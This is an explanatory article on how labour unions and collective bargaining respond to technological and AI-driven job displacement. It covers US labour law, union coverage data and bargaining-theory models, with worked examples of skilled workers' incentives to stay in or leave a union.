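# Labour unions and technological displacement: what collective bargaining protects, and where it falls short for skilled workers

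## Who can bargain, over what, and how displacement reaches workers

A labour union is an organisation of workers that negotiates with employers over pay and conditions. Technological displacement is the loss of a job, or of the tasks that made up a job, to a machine or a program. Unions have resisted, delayed and sometimes welcomed displacement since the first mechanised factories, and since 2023 American unions have been writing terms on artificial intelligence into their contracts. Researchers disagree about how much workers gain by responding to new technology collectively. A union can win terms that hardly anyone could win alone, but it negotiates for a group, and a worker with rare skills may be able to ask for more than the group's contract allows.

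In collective bargaining, a union settles pay and conditions with an employer, or a group of employers, for all the workers in a defined unit, such as the nurses of one hospital. In individual negotiation, a worker settles terms with the employer alone, usually at hiring, at an annual review or when another firm has made an offer. The law professor Cynthia Estlund points out in *Losing Leverage* (2023) that most workers without a union are offered a package of terms to take or leave, and that whatever power they have comes from being able to leave for something better.

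### How the loss arrives, and on whom

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers and buys software that does half of their work. It can dismiss 50 people, or it can rely on attrition, which means not replacing those who leave. If one handler in ten leaves each year, the staff falls to 50 in between six and seven years without any dismissals. The insurer can also keep all 100 on shorter hours, send the remaining work to a cheaper contractor, or decide that checking the software's output takes less skill than judging a claim and pay less for it.

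Dismissals and pay cuts hurt incumbents, the workers already on the payroll when the technology arrives. Attrition spares incumbents but hurts entrants, the people the insurer would have hired over those six years. Entrants have no vote in the union, and most will never know that the jobs existed. Estlund, who favours stronger job protection, acknowledges that shielding incumbents from replacement can worsen the prospects of people looking for work, especially new entrants.

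"Protection" can also mean different things. A union may defend the pay rate, so that whoever handles claims still earns, say, $40 an hour, however few handlers remain. It may defend the job, with a ban on layoffs or a rule on how many handlers each office must have. Or it may defend the person, through severance pay, retraining or a transfer, so that someone whose job is cut still has an income. A contract can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If an employer cuts 50 of its 100 handlers, a high pay rate with no limit on layoffs helps only the 50 who stay.

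### What an American employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act, passed in 1935 and heavily amended in 1947, governs most private employers in the United States. Once a majority of the workers in a unit choose a union, it exclusively represents everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. The employer must then bargain with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that enforces the Act. Its *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* lists bypassing the union to deal directly with the workers it represents as an unlawful practice. A star programmer in a unionised firm therefore cannot use a rival's offer to negotiate a raise directly with the employer unless the union's contract allows it, as contracts for athletes and screenwriters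 do.

According to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, the duty to bargain requires sincere talks, but neither side has to concede anything, and the employer may put its last offer into effect if the talks reach an impasse.

This duty clearly covers pay, the order of layoffs, and work rules, which are the contract terms on how many workers a task needs, who may do it and by what method. Decisions to eliminate the work altogether are harder to classify, and two Supreme Court cases set the boundary.

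In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a company should have bargained with its union before contracting out maintenance work at its plant in Emeryville, California. In July 1959, four days before the maintenance workers' contract expired, the company told their union that it was giving the work to a contractor and that negotiating a new contract would be pointless. It expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely through lower fringe benefits, better scheduling and stricter work quotas. The Court reasoned that the same work continued in the same plant, the company invested no capital, and its aim was to cut labour costs, which unions and employers regularly negotiate. It upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay.

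Justice Potter Stewart, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. He wrote that a firm's decision to invest in labour-saving machinery lies at "the core of entrepreneurial control", so the firm has no duty to bargain over it. His opinion was not binding, but the Court drew on it in the second case, in 1981.

First National Maintenance supplied cleaners to a nursing home in Brooklyn. The home had cut its weekly fee from $500 to $250, and when First National could not get the fee restored, it cancelled the contract. About 35 workers, who had voted for a union four months earlier, lost their jobs on three days' notice, and the company refused to bargain over the decision. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer must bargain over the effects of closing part of its business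 for purely economic reasons, but not over the decision itself. The majority weighed what bargaining would add against the burden on the business. They reasoned that a union would nearly always try to stop or delay a closure, that management might need speed and secrecy, and that the union could still offer concessions and ideas during the talks on effects.

The judge who first heard the case had seen it differently. He thought that talks might have moved the cleaners to other sites or persuaded the nursing home to hire them. The home had declined to do so because its contract with First National barred it from hiring them for 90 days, a clause that First National could presumably have waived. Early talks might have brought up this option, although prompt talks on the effects might have done so too. The cleaners' union eventually agreed severance pay with the company. That is typical of bargaining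 over effects, which can win workers money, notice and transfer rights after the employer has already decided what will happen to their jobs.

Neither case decided whether an employer must bargain over replacing workers with machines. A footnote in the 1981 opinion leaves automation to be judged on the facts of each case, and rulings since have gone both ways. Estlund cites one in which the NLRB required bargaining over the introduction of desktop computers, because they changed the enterprise little, and another in which it required none over a technological streamlining of operations, because that changed the firm's "scope and direction". She infers that the more capital an employer invests, and often the more jobs it eliminates, the less likely it is to have to bargain over the decision. Much also depends on whether the employer wanted to save on labour or to change its business, and a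 firm that installs an AI system will often want both.

Unions can write limits into the contract itself instead of relying on these precedents. The employer cannot change those limits without the union's consent while the contract runs. Recent AI clauses work this way, but the technique is old. A Labor Department study cited in the *Fibreboard* opinion found limits on subcontracting in 378 of 1,687 agreements. In 1981, terms that gave a union a say in larger changes to the business were still rare, while terms on notice of such changes and bargaining over their effects were more common.

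### The strike, and the right to replace strikers

Since the employer has no duty to agree, a union's proposals carry weight mainly because its members can stop work. American law weakens that threat. According to NLRB guidance, employers cannot dismiss workers who strike over pay or conditions, known as "economic strikers", but can hire permanent replacements for them. When the strike ends, a striker whose job has gone to a replacement has to wait for a suitable opening. The rule dates from a 1938 Supreme Court opinion, and nearly all other advanced industrial democracies reject it. Estlund argues that employers' growing readiness to use it since the 1970s helped bring about the near disappearance of private-sector strikes.

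Employers may not permanently replace workers who strike over an unfair labour practice, such as an unlawful refusal to bargain. But the law on when employers must bargain over automation is unsettled. Workers who walk out because their firm would not discuss a new machine may learn only years later, when the case is over, whether the firm had a duty to discuss it, and so whether their jobs were safe during the strike.

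### Who has no right to bargain

The 1947 amendments excluded supervisors from the Act. A supervisor is anyone with authority to use independent judgment in hiring, dismissing, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees, or in similar decisions. Supervisors may join a union, but employers do not have to bargain with it on their behalf. The Supreme Court later excluded managers as well, meaning people who form and carry out the employer's policies. In 1980 it applied that exclusion to the professors of a private university because of their say in academic decisions. The Act also excludes independent contractors, and therefore most freelancers.

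These lines divide skilled workers in particular. A software engineer covered by the Act can lose that coverage after a promotion to lead a team. The NLRB may not place professionals, roughly those whose work rests on advanced study and judgment, in a unit with other employees unless a majority of the professionals vote for it. They can therefore refuse to share a contract and a pay scale with less skilled colleagues, which may help explain why skilled workers so often stay outside unions.

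Workers without a union have little legal protection when a firm decides to replace them. The American default is employment at will, which lets an employer dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, unless the motive is illegal, such as race or union activity. A 1988 law requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or of a mass layoff that affects 50 or more people at one site. It does not require them to justify or discuss the layoff, and it does not apply to slow attrition.

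Many European countries also have works councils, which all employees of a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. The employer must inform and consult the council before it reorganises the work. Estlund notes that American private employers could not create such a body, because federal labour law leaves unions as the only formal means of collective representation.

### Who has a union contract

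Coverage is the share of workers whose terms are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they are union members. In 2025 unions represented 16.5 million American wage and salary workers, or 11.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). About 1.8 million of them were not members. These estimates average eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. Coverage differs widely between public and private employers, and even more between occupations.

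| Group | Share with union representation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Public sector | 36.4% |
| Private sector | 6.8% |
| Education, training and library occupations | 35.9% |
| Office and administrative support occupations | 9.9% |
| Legal occupations | 8.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations | 7.6% |
| Business and financial operations occupations | 5.8% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 4.4% |
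| Finance industry | 1.1% |

The share of private-sector workers who are union members fell from 16.5% in 1983 to 5.9% in 2025, according to CEPR's *Union membership stagnated in 2025*. Public-sector coverage has held up better, but it depends on separate laws that governments can change. An executive order by President Trump took bargaining rights away from more than a million federal workers, and the House of Representatives voted in December 2025 to restore them.

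Low coverage does not show that workers dislike unions. *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, from the union-allied Economic Policy Institute, cites a survey in which 43% of non-union workers said they would vote for a union at their workplace. The Institute estimates from this that more than 50 million people wanted a union but could not get one. That is a stretch, since a survey answer doesn't commit anyone to voting that way and many of those people have never had a union vote. But the share was 27% in 1977, so interest has grown while membership has shrunk.

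Current AI systems produce text, figures and code, as programmers, financial analysts, paralegals and office clerks do. Unions represent at most about one in ten workers in any of these occupational groups. Teachers are the large exception, and most work for local governments. Exposure to AI does not always lead to displacement, since a tool that does part of a job can raise demand for the people who do the rest. But if AI does displace office workers, most of them will have no union contract to invoke. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) puts the number of American workers without union representation at about 130 million.

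Programmers have had a financial reason not to mind lacking a union. Among full-time workers in computer and mathematical occupations, median weekly pay in 2025 was $1,654 for those with union representation and $2,045 for those without. Across the whole workforce, represented workers had the higher median, at $1,386 against $1,174. These medians are not adjusted for age, region, employer or exact job, so they cannot show that a union lowers a programmer's pay, but a programmer considering a union is likely to see them first.

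## What bargaining theory says: outside options, replaceability and cheap machines

Whether a union would help a programmer or a claims handler depends largely on what the worker and the firm would each have if talks failed. For the worker, this outside option is usually the next best job, or else unemployment benefits. For the firm, it is the profit it could still make by giving the work to another person or a machine. The two sides bargain over the surplus, which is the value an agreement creates beyond their outside options.

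Economists usually work out the wage with a formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash:

w = b + β(p − b − f)

Here w is the wage, p the value of the work to the firm, b the worker's outside option and f the firm's. The term in brackets is the surplus, and β (beta) is the worker's bargaining power, the share of the surplus the worker gets, between 0 and 1. Nash's solution is the wage that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, w − b for the worker and p − w − f for the firm, each raised to the power of that side's share of the surplus.

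### A program that does the same work

Suppose a claims handler's work is worth $100 an hour to an insurer, she could earn $60 elsewhere, and the insurer has nobody else to do the job. The surplus is $40. If her bargaining power, β, is 0.5, she gets half the surplus on top of her $60, so her wage is $80.

Then a software company offers a program that does the same work for $70 an hour. The insurer can now make $30 an hour without her, so f rises from 0 to 30, the surplus shrinks to $10 and her wage falls to $65. This happens even though her skill and her offers elsewhere have not changed and the insurer has not bought the program.

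If the price drops to $50, the insurer will pay her at most $50, but she will not stay for less than $60, so they cannot agree on a wage. She can still negotiate the terms on which she leaves.

One handler can do little to lower f, because the insurer can cover for one absence, but a hundred handlers acting together can do more. The insurer has to install the program, connect it to its records and check its decisions against those of people who know the work. If everyone walks out during this changeover, claims pile up. Suppose the insurer would then make only $10 an hour on each job. With f at 10, the wage is $75 until the program can run without the handlers. After that, f is 50 whatever the union does. A union can therefore have real but temporary leverage over a technology that replaces its members.

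The union may do best to offer a quick changeover in return for severance pay. If it could delay the changeover for a year of 2,000 working hours, the insurer would make $25 an hour on each job instead of $50, and lose $50,000 per handler. Each handler would earn $75 an hour instead of the $60 available elsewhere, and gain $30,000. Any severance payment between $30,000 and $50,000 per handler would leave both sides better off than the delay. The American rule that lets employers permanently replace strikers weakens the union's bargaining position, because an insurer that can hire replacements within a week loses much less from a walkout.

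A handler with a standing offer of $90 an hour elsewhere would have earned $95 before the program arrived. When the program costs $70, she takes the other job and loses $5 an hour. But that offer depends on the other employer needing her. If every insurer buys the program, the best job left may be one outside insurance at $40. With the program at $50, she would then stay for $45. An insurer that can use the program will not pay her more than its price, and this ceiling also appears in models with no bargaining. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace perfectly earn exactly what the AI costs.

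### Whether an unused threat lowers pay

Estlund hypothesises that a realistic option to replace workers reduces their power even if the firm never uses it. She calls this a "replacement-threat effect" and compares it with the way non-union firms raise pay to keep unions out. She adds that the effect is strongest for workers without scarce skills. That holds when the replacements are other people, but a skill is no longer scarce once a program can do the same work.

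*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) builds the same idea into a model of the American economy. In the model, a firm with an open job automates it if the cost is low enough and otherwise advertises for a worker. Because the firm may automate later if it finds nobody suitable, it loses less when talks with a candidate fail, and so it pays less. This holds wages down most in booms, when workers are hard to find and would otherwise win large raises. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to data from 1985 to 2018 and estimated that, without the threat of automation, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people would swing 36% less relative to wages. They also found that when computing equipment got cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries most exposed to automation, even after allowing for union membership and offshoring. Some firms in those industries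 did automate, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of the threat alone.

Leduc and Liu put the firm's alternative directly into Nash's formula, as the insurer example did. Game theorists have disputed this step since the 1980s. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two sides who take turns making offers. If they settle because talks might collapse for good, the formula should contain what each side would have after a collapse. If they settle because delay is costly, it should contain each side's income or losses during the dispute, such as strike pay for the worker and lost sales for the firm. An outside option then acts only as a limit, with no effect on the deal unless one side would do better by taking it.

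Suppose that during a dispute each handler gets strike pay worth $40 an hour, while the insurer loses $20 an hour on each idle job. Splitting the difference again gives a wage of $80, which leaves the insurer $20. A program at $85 would leave it only $15, so its threat to buy one is not credible.

| Hourly cost of the program | Wage if outside options enter the split | Wage if they only set limits |
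|---|---|---|
| No program | $80 | $80 |
| $85 | $72.50 | $80 |
| $70 | $65 | $70 |
| $50 | No deal | No deal |

The disagreement matters most for machines that cost more than the worker. If outside options only set limits on the bargain, a union can ignore such machines and should put its money into a strike fund.

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that bargainers behaved much as this second view predicts, and that its predictions did well against those of the conventional split. However, the subjects were dividing a sum of money in a laboratory, and the theory's predictions depend on the bargaining rules. In models where a bargainer can walk out as soon as the other side refuses an offer, even a poor outside option changes the deal.

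Each view may hold for only some workers. A job applicant who turns down an offer may find that the firm has moved on to the next candidate, so she runs a serious risk that talks will end for good, but a union and an employer who have dealt with each other for decades nearly always reach an agreement. If that is right, a machine that the employer could buy but doesn't should lower the pay of people who negotiate alone more than the pay of people under a union contract.

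### When to bargain together

Whether workers gain by uniting depends on how easily they can replace one another. Suppose a firm has two teams whose joint output is worth $100. Everyone's outside option is zero, and the parties split every surplus evenly. If the teams form one union, the workers get $50, or $25 a team.

Suppose the teams do much the same work, and either could produce $80 on its own. If they bargain separately and one walks out, the firm makes a new deal with the other and keeps $40, half of what that team produces. If both teams reach agreements, the firm gets $60 and each team gets $20. Each agreement is then worth $20 to the firm as well as to the team, because the firm would have only $40 without it. The teams would do better in one union than by bargaining separately.

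An airline cannot fly without both pilots and mechanics, so if either group walks out, the firm has nothing. If the two groups bargain separately, they and the firm each get a third of the $100 total, or about $33, whereas each group would get $25 in a joint union. In this example, separate and joint bargaining would pay the workers the same if one team alone could produce exactly half of the total.

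Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, showed that groups of workers who can replace each other form a joint union, while groups who complement each other organise separately. The firm prefers separate unions in the first case and a joint union in the second. Upmann and Müller (2014), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, are more pessimistic about joint unions. In their model, at least one of two groups always gains by having its own union, and in some cases both are worse off in a joint one.

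By this logic the claims handlers should unite, because they can all do each other's work. But the program can do their work too, and they cannot bring it into a union. New technology can also change which workers should unite. If software lets claims handlers do work that used to need a lawyer, lawyers and handlers become competitors rather than complements, and the lawyers then have a reason to join the handlers' union.

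The sums for separate talks follow Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, who assumed that nobody can be held to an agreed wage, so the firm renegotiates with all the remaining workers when one leaves. Each worker's pay is then their Shapley value, the average of what they add over every order in which the group could have assembled. The firm and the two similar teams could assemble in six orders. A given team adds $80 in one of them, $20 in two and nothing in three, so its average is $20. This kind of bargaining gives a firm a reason to hire more people than it otherwise would, because with each extra worker it loses less when any one of them leaves. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, later showed that Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining procedure does not produce these shares, and designed another that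 does.

A lone worker has some bargaining power in such models. Wolinsky (1996), in *A Theory of the Firm with Non-Binding Employment Contracts*, points out that a worker who quits takes away her own output and also weakens the firm's bargaining position with those who stay. The lost output is large when a rare specialist quits, but both effects are tiny for one of a hundred claims handlers, and the firm can hire someone else.

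Juan Jacobo's *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (2023) compares individual and collective bargaining in an economy where firms can mechanise some tasks. In its model, a worker who bargains alone gets her outside option plus a share of what one more worker adds to output. The share depends on whether she finds another employer before the firm finds another candidate. It falls towards zero when there are few vacancies per unemployed person, and agreements that stop workers from moving to competitors also reduce it.

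If the workers bargain together and the talks fail, the firm loses all of them and has to rehire its entire workforce in the next period. The union can therefore claim a share of average output per worker, which is higher than what one more worker adds because it includes what the firm's equipment contributes. If the last handler adds $100 and the average is $120, a wage of $80 under individual bargaining rises to at least $90 under collective bargaining, with the same outside option and the same share. The extra $10 is part of the return on the insurer's investment, which a worker bargaining alone could not have claimed.

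In this model, automation affects the individual's share in two ways. It weakens workers by ending jobs faster, but strengthens them by making future income count for more. They lose only if the first effect is larger. Lower wages then discourage further automation, as in early factories and mines, where child labour was so cheap that owners had little use for some machines.

However, the collective wage depends on the favourable assumption that the firm can replace strikers only with other workers. If a program could do the work during the strike, the union's advantage would shrink, as it did at the insurer. In Jacobo's model, laws and institutions that strengthen labour raise workers' share of income in the long run, but they also raise unemployment.

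### Bargaining over pay alone, or over pay and jobs

Pay above the outside option speeds up replacement when the union settles the wage and the firm decides how many people to employ. Suppose the insurer's 100 handlers each produce $100 an hour and could earn $60 elsewhere. Some handle harder claims than others, so the cost of automating their jobs runs evenly from $50 to $100 an hour. The insurer automates every job that a machine can do for less than the wage. At a wage of $60 it automates 20 jobs, and at $80 it automates 60.

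A union that wants the largest total gain for its members would still choose $80. The 40 remaining handlers each earn $20 an hour more than they could elsewhere, for a total gain of $800 an hour, compared with $600 at a wage of $70 or $90. But 40 of the 60 lost jobs went to machines that cost more than $60 an hour, and the handlers would have done that work for less.

*Wage Bargaining and Employment* (McDonald and Solow, 1981) shows how the two sides can avoid this waste by bargaining over pay and employment together, an idea the economist Wassily Leontief had raised 35 years earlier. If the insurer agrees to keep 80 handlers at $72, its profit rises from $2,900 to $3,140 an hour, since it no longer pays for expensive machines. The members' total gain rises from $800 to $960 because twice as many of them are employed, though each earns a lower wage.

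Once the wage is $72, the insurer would like to automate another 24 jobs, so the deal needs a clause that stops it. Unions rarely negotiate total headcount and more often negotiate work rules, such as a minimum crew for each machine. McDonald and Solow conjectured that these rules would have nearly the same effect. Clark (1990), in *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture*, showed that in general they do not, because the firm can still choose how many machines to run.

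Employers may also prefer to bargain over pay alone. Dowrick (1985), in *Why Employers Prefer Not to Bargain over Jobs*, showed that this can make a firm more profit because fear of layoffs holds down wage demands. American law often allows employers to insist on it, since it is uncertain whether they must bargain over a decision to automate, and they have no duty to agree.

Some evidence suggests that real contracts cover jobs all the same, at least implicitly. The number of jobs depends on the union wage if the insurer sets employment alone, but on what workers could earn elsewhere if the two sides bargain over both wages and jobs. In the example, the 80 jobs follow from the $60 outside option and would be the same at a union wage of $70 or $75. *Efficient and Inefficient Employment Outcomes*, a study of Canadian private-sector union contracts signed between 1978 and 1984, found that employment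 did fall when outside wages rose, as it should under joint bargaining. A model in which firms set employment alone sometimes fitted the data credibly too, but its results shifted with the assumptions.

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm's saving from automating a task is the wage minus the cost of the AI, so every raise makes automation more attractive, while severance negotiated in advance reduces the saving and slows automation. For example, an insurer that replaces an $80-an-hour worker with a $70-an-hour program saves $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year. It would take two years to earn back a $40,000 severance payment. A union may therefore preserve jobs for longer by negotiating severance than by defending the pay rate.

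### The fear of later demands

Many new tools make workers more productive without replacing them, but a strong union can deter employers from investing in such tools, even when its members would have benefited. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a tool raises the value of a handler's work from $100 to $130 an hour and costs the insurer $20 an hour over its life, which the insurer cannot recover after the purchase. Before the purchase, the wage is $80 and the profit is $20. Afterwards, the handlers bargain over the full $130, because the insurer has already spent the money. The wage rises to $95 and the profit after paying for the tool falls to $15, so an insurer that expects this will not buy the tool.

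Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that firms in this position behave as if equipment cost more than its price, and that the markup grows with union power. In the example, the insurer keeps half of whatever the tool earns, so a tool that costs $20 has to earn $40. Grout also found that beyond a certain level of power, a union makes itself worse off. If the handlers' share is 0.3, the insurer buys the tool and they earn $81, but if it is 0.4, the insurer does not buy the tool and they earn $76.

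The usual solution is a long contract. If the two sides agree on $85 before the purchase, the insurer makes $25 and both are better off than without the tool. But the contract has to last about as long as the tool. A firm that buys equipment with a ten-year life under a three-year contract will still worry about the other seven years. Individual workers can cause the same problem. A specialist who is the only person able to run a new system can ask for a raise once the firm depends on it, and no contract can fully prevent this because the specialist has the right to quit.

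A firm whose machines need no operators faces no later demands from them, so the fear of hold-up mainly discourages investment in tools that make workers more valuable. High union pay also makes machines that replace workers more attractive. Together, these effects could push investment in the direction workers least want. *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) lists several models with other results. In one, a firm installs extra equipment in advance to lower the wage it will later have to pay. In another, a strong union helps its employer win a patent race. Statistics are needed to determine how unions affect investment in practice.

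Dowrick and Spencer asked when a union should welcome a tool that lets each member do more. With wages fixed, the answer depends on how much extra business the lower costs bring in. If each claims handler at an insurer can settle 1% more claims, the insurer needs more handlers if its business grows by more than 1%, and fewer if it grows by less.

A single insurer can grow a lot by taking customers from its rivals, so a union confined to that company has reason to accept the tool. A union for the whole industry also represents the handlers at those rivals, who lose work when their employers lose customers. Demand for labour across an industry tends to respond weakly to the cost of that labour. Of eight estimates that Dowrick and Spencer cite, six imply that a 10% fall in wages would raise employment by less than 5%. An industry-wide union is therefore more likely to resist, and so is a craft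 union whose members do one indispensable part of the work.

A pay rise can make up for lost jobs, but the union usually has to accept the tool before it knows how big the rise will be, and neither side can make a fully credible promise about later wages. Even so, most union representatives in a 1984 survey of 775 British workplaces favoured technical change, while 27% were slightly resistant and 6% strongly resistant. Dowrick and Spencer's results apply to tools that make workers more productive, not to a program that can do the whole job for less than the worker could earn elsewhere.

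## Why skilled workers may leave a union: the theory

The claims handlers in the examples so far all earned the same wage, so a raise for one was a raise for everyone. Most unions, however, represent people whose work differs in value, and their pay scales usually narrow the wage gap between more and less skilled members, which economists call wage compression. Compression lowers a skilled member's wage, and how long she accepts this depends on what she could earn elsewhere.

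### How far unions narrow pay gaps

*Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) compares American households with and without a union member since 1936, using about 980,000 survey responses, mostly from Gallup polls, and later government data. Union households had incomes 10% to 20% higher than similar non-union households, and the advantage shrank by about four percentage points for each extra year of schooling. At that rate, a union that raises a high-school graduate's household income by 20% raises a college graduate's by about 4%.

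Some of that difference may reflect who takes union jobs. An employer who has to pay the union rate can pick the best of the less skilled applicants, while the most able skilled workers look for jobs where they can earn more. Research by the economist David Card, which Farber and colleagues cite, suggests that these two biases roughly cancel out in the average union wage premium. But they would still make the gap in the premium between more and less educated workers look larger than it is.

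Unions also do not always compress pay. *What Do (Thousands of) Unions Do?* (Derenoncourt, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 4,800 unions in Brazil, where a firm's main activity and location determine which union represents its workers. It followed people who changed jobs to separate the union's effect on pay from the firm's. The average union raised pay by only 1.8% and slightly widened the gap between more and less educated workers. The top quarter of unions raised pay by an average of 10.7%, close to the American figure, and unions with high pay premiums tended to narrow the gap.

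### When leaving pays

In *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality* (2001), Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante modelled how new technology affects a union of skilled and unskilled workers. A numerical example makes their model easier to follow.

Suppose that 40% of an insurer's claims handlers are skilled, so the skilled share λ (lambda) is 0.4. A skilled handler's work is worth η (eta) = $60 an hour and an unskilled handler's φ (phi) = $40. At a software company, a skilled handler's work would be worth A times η, or $75 an hour if A is 1.25. Software companies have no use for unskilled handlers. Anyone who changes employer has to learn how the new firm works, at a cost equivalent to e = $20 an hour. Competition leaves firms no profit, so each pays out the full value of its workers' output in wages.

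Without a union, skilled handlers earn $60 and unskilled ones $40. The skilled stay at the insurer, because a software job would leave them with $75 − $20 = $55.

Then the handlers form a union, which sets pay by majority vote. The unskilled are the majority, so they vote to lower skilled pay as far as they can and share the proceeds. They have to stop at $55, since below that the skilled would leave. Moving to another insurer wouldn't help a skilled handler either, as she would earn $60 there but pay the same $20 to switch. For every 100 handlers, the 40 skilled ones give up $5 each, and the resulting $200 an hour gives the 60 unskilled ones an extra $3.33. In general:

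unskilled pay = φ + [λ/(1 − λ)][e − (A − 1)η]

Here (A − 1)η is the hourly pay a skilled worker would gain by moving, and e is what the move would cost her. The union can redistribute only the amount by which e exceeds (A − 1)η, so it survives only while η ≤ e/(A − 1).

| A | What a skilled handler would have after leaving | Skilled pay | Unskilled pay | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | $49 | $49 | $47.33 | Survives |
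| 1.25 | $55 | $55 | $43.33 | Survives |
| 1.4 | $64 | $64 in the new job | $40 | Fails |

At A = 1.4, a skilled handler would leave even if the union let her keep the full $60. Once the skilled leave, the unskilled have nobody to share with and no reason to keep the union. At A = 1.15, the skilled stay on worse terms than before because their alternatives are worse. The union's hold over them ends only when everyone earns the same $48, at an A of about 1.13.

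Technology that favours skill can act through A or η. If the value of skilled work at the insurer rises from $60 to $70 while A stays at 1.25, unskilled pay falls from $43.33 to $41.67, even though unskilled work is worth as much as before. Without a union, unskilled pay would be $40 in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that union decline amplified the rise in American and British wage inequality but did not start it.

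In their model, a union also shrinks before it breaks up. People who pay for an education know that they will be skilled and go straight to the software companies. The rest join the union before they know whether they have the ability. When A rises from 1.15 to 1.25, the most that someone would pay for an education, in the same hourly terms, rises from $21 to $27, so fewer young people join the union. American data fit this pattern. Until the late 1980s, union membership among men fell fastest in the youngest group. College enrolment began to climb around 1980, when membership began its rapid decline.

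Instead of quitting, skilled workers can form their own union to escape a compressed pay scale. Acemoglu and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Albert Rees, in which the motormen of the New York subway broke away from their union, formed their own and struck successfully for wider pay differences. Horn and Wolinsky's theory of separate unions would also predict this, because the subway cannot run without motormen. The 2001 model leaves out both this option and unions that set minimum terms but leave individual pay free.

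### What the skilled lose when they go

In the example, average pay is $48 with or without the union, because the union only moves money from one group to the other. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered unions that do something useful. If skilled workers leave such a union, people can be worse off overall.

One such service is training. Suppose training an unskilled handler costs the insurer $4 an hour, and half of those it trains become skilled. The average gain is $10, so the training is worthwhile. But workers cannot buy it from the firm, because no court could check whether the firm had trained them. The firm will pay for it only if it profits from turning unskilled workers into skilled ones, which requires compressed pay, meaning that skilled workers earn less than they produce. Compressed pay also tempts the firm to dismiss unskilled workers and poach skilled ones from rivals, but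 union rules on hiring and dismissal prevent both.

At A = 1.25, this arrangement just holds. At A = 1.3, the insurer has to pay skilled workers $58 to keep them, and the $2 it earns on each doesn't cover the training. The training stops and the union breaks up, even though a skilled handler would still lose by moving to a software company. For every 100 handlers, the economy loses output worth $360 an hour after training costs. The loss arises because skilled workers consider only their own pay, so Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that they leave the union too soon. Unskilled pay also drops abruptly at the breaking point, from $43.20 to $40.

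The union's other service is insurance. A new handler does not know whether she will earn $60 or $40. If she dislikes risk, she would prefer a guaranteed $48. A union contract can provide this, but an outside insurer could not, because she and her employer could together hide how productive she is. When A is below about 1.13, everyone gets $48. Between 1.13 and 1.33, the insurance is partial, with the same pay as in the table. Above 1.33, the more productive handlers leave and the insurance disappears, although all of them would have signed up for it at the start.

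Unions do provide insurance in practice. In *Labor Unions and Social Insurance*, Aizawa, Fang and Komatsu (2025) found that unionised American firms are more likely to offer health insurance and job security. They also found that the introduction of the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid in the 1960s lowered both union membership and the number of union elections, as one would expect if some workers had valued unions for their benefits. In their model, replacing employers' health plans with tax-funded insurance for everyone would lower the share of workers in unions by 3.4 percentage points.

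### If AI worsens skilled workers' alternatives

Acemoglu and colleagues wrote about technology that raised demand for skilled workers. AI may lower demand for some of them, and what follows is an inference from the model, not one of their findings.

If AI lowers what other employers would pay, A falls. A drop from 1.25 to 1.15 cuts skilled pay from $55 to $49 and makes the union more stable, because skilled workers are less likely to leave. But they would earn $60 at the same insurer without a union, so poor outside options alone don't give them a reason to organise.

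Skilled workers have a reason to stay in a union if it can win something from the employer. The model rules this out by assuming that firms make no profit, which Acemoglu and colleagues list among its limits. But unions do win a share of profits. Beauregard, Lemieux and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Union Jobs Pay More?*, estimated that unions raise the pay of the workers they represent by about 9%, after separating this effect from other reasons why union jobs pay more.

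A union needs to take less from its skilled members when it can get more from the employer. Suppose the insurer makes a profit of $10 an hour per handler, which a union could claim and a lone handler could not. At A = 1.4, where the union failed before, it could now pay the skilled $64 and the unskilled $54, and both groups would stay. At A = 1.15, the majority could impose equal pay of $58, and the skilled would lose $2 an hour by being in the union, compared with $11 when there was no profit to share.

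The model also assumes that the firm has no alternative to its workers, so nobody in it loses a job to a machine. If a machine is added, the union helps protect skilled workers from being replaced. At A = 1.15, the union insurer pays a skilled handler $49 for work worth $60, so it has no reason to buy a program that does the same work for $50. A non-union insurer paying her $60 would buy the program or cut her wage to $50. In the union firm, the unskilled workers are at risk instead. The insurer loses $7.33 an hour on each of them and would like to dismiss them even without a machine, so a contract that compresses pay also has to limit layoffs.

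The insurance argument applies most directly to people who cannot tell whether AI will make their skills more or less valuable. Ten programmers who expect that the work of four of them will be worth $60 an hour and that of the other six only $40, but don't know which, have good reason to agree on a pay scale now. They have to do it before they find out, because afterwards the four will refuse. Even with an agreement, the four may leave, since they are likely to have the best outside offers. If AI lowers the value of all ten programmers' work, nobody in the group can compensate the others, so the money has to come from outside, for example from the employer as severance pay or from the state as unemployment benefits.

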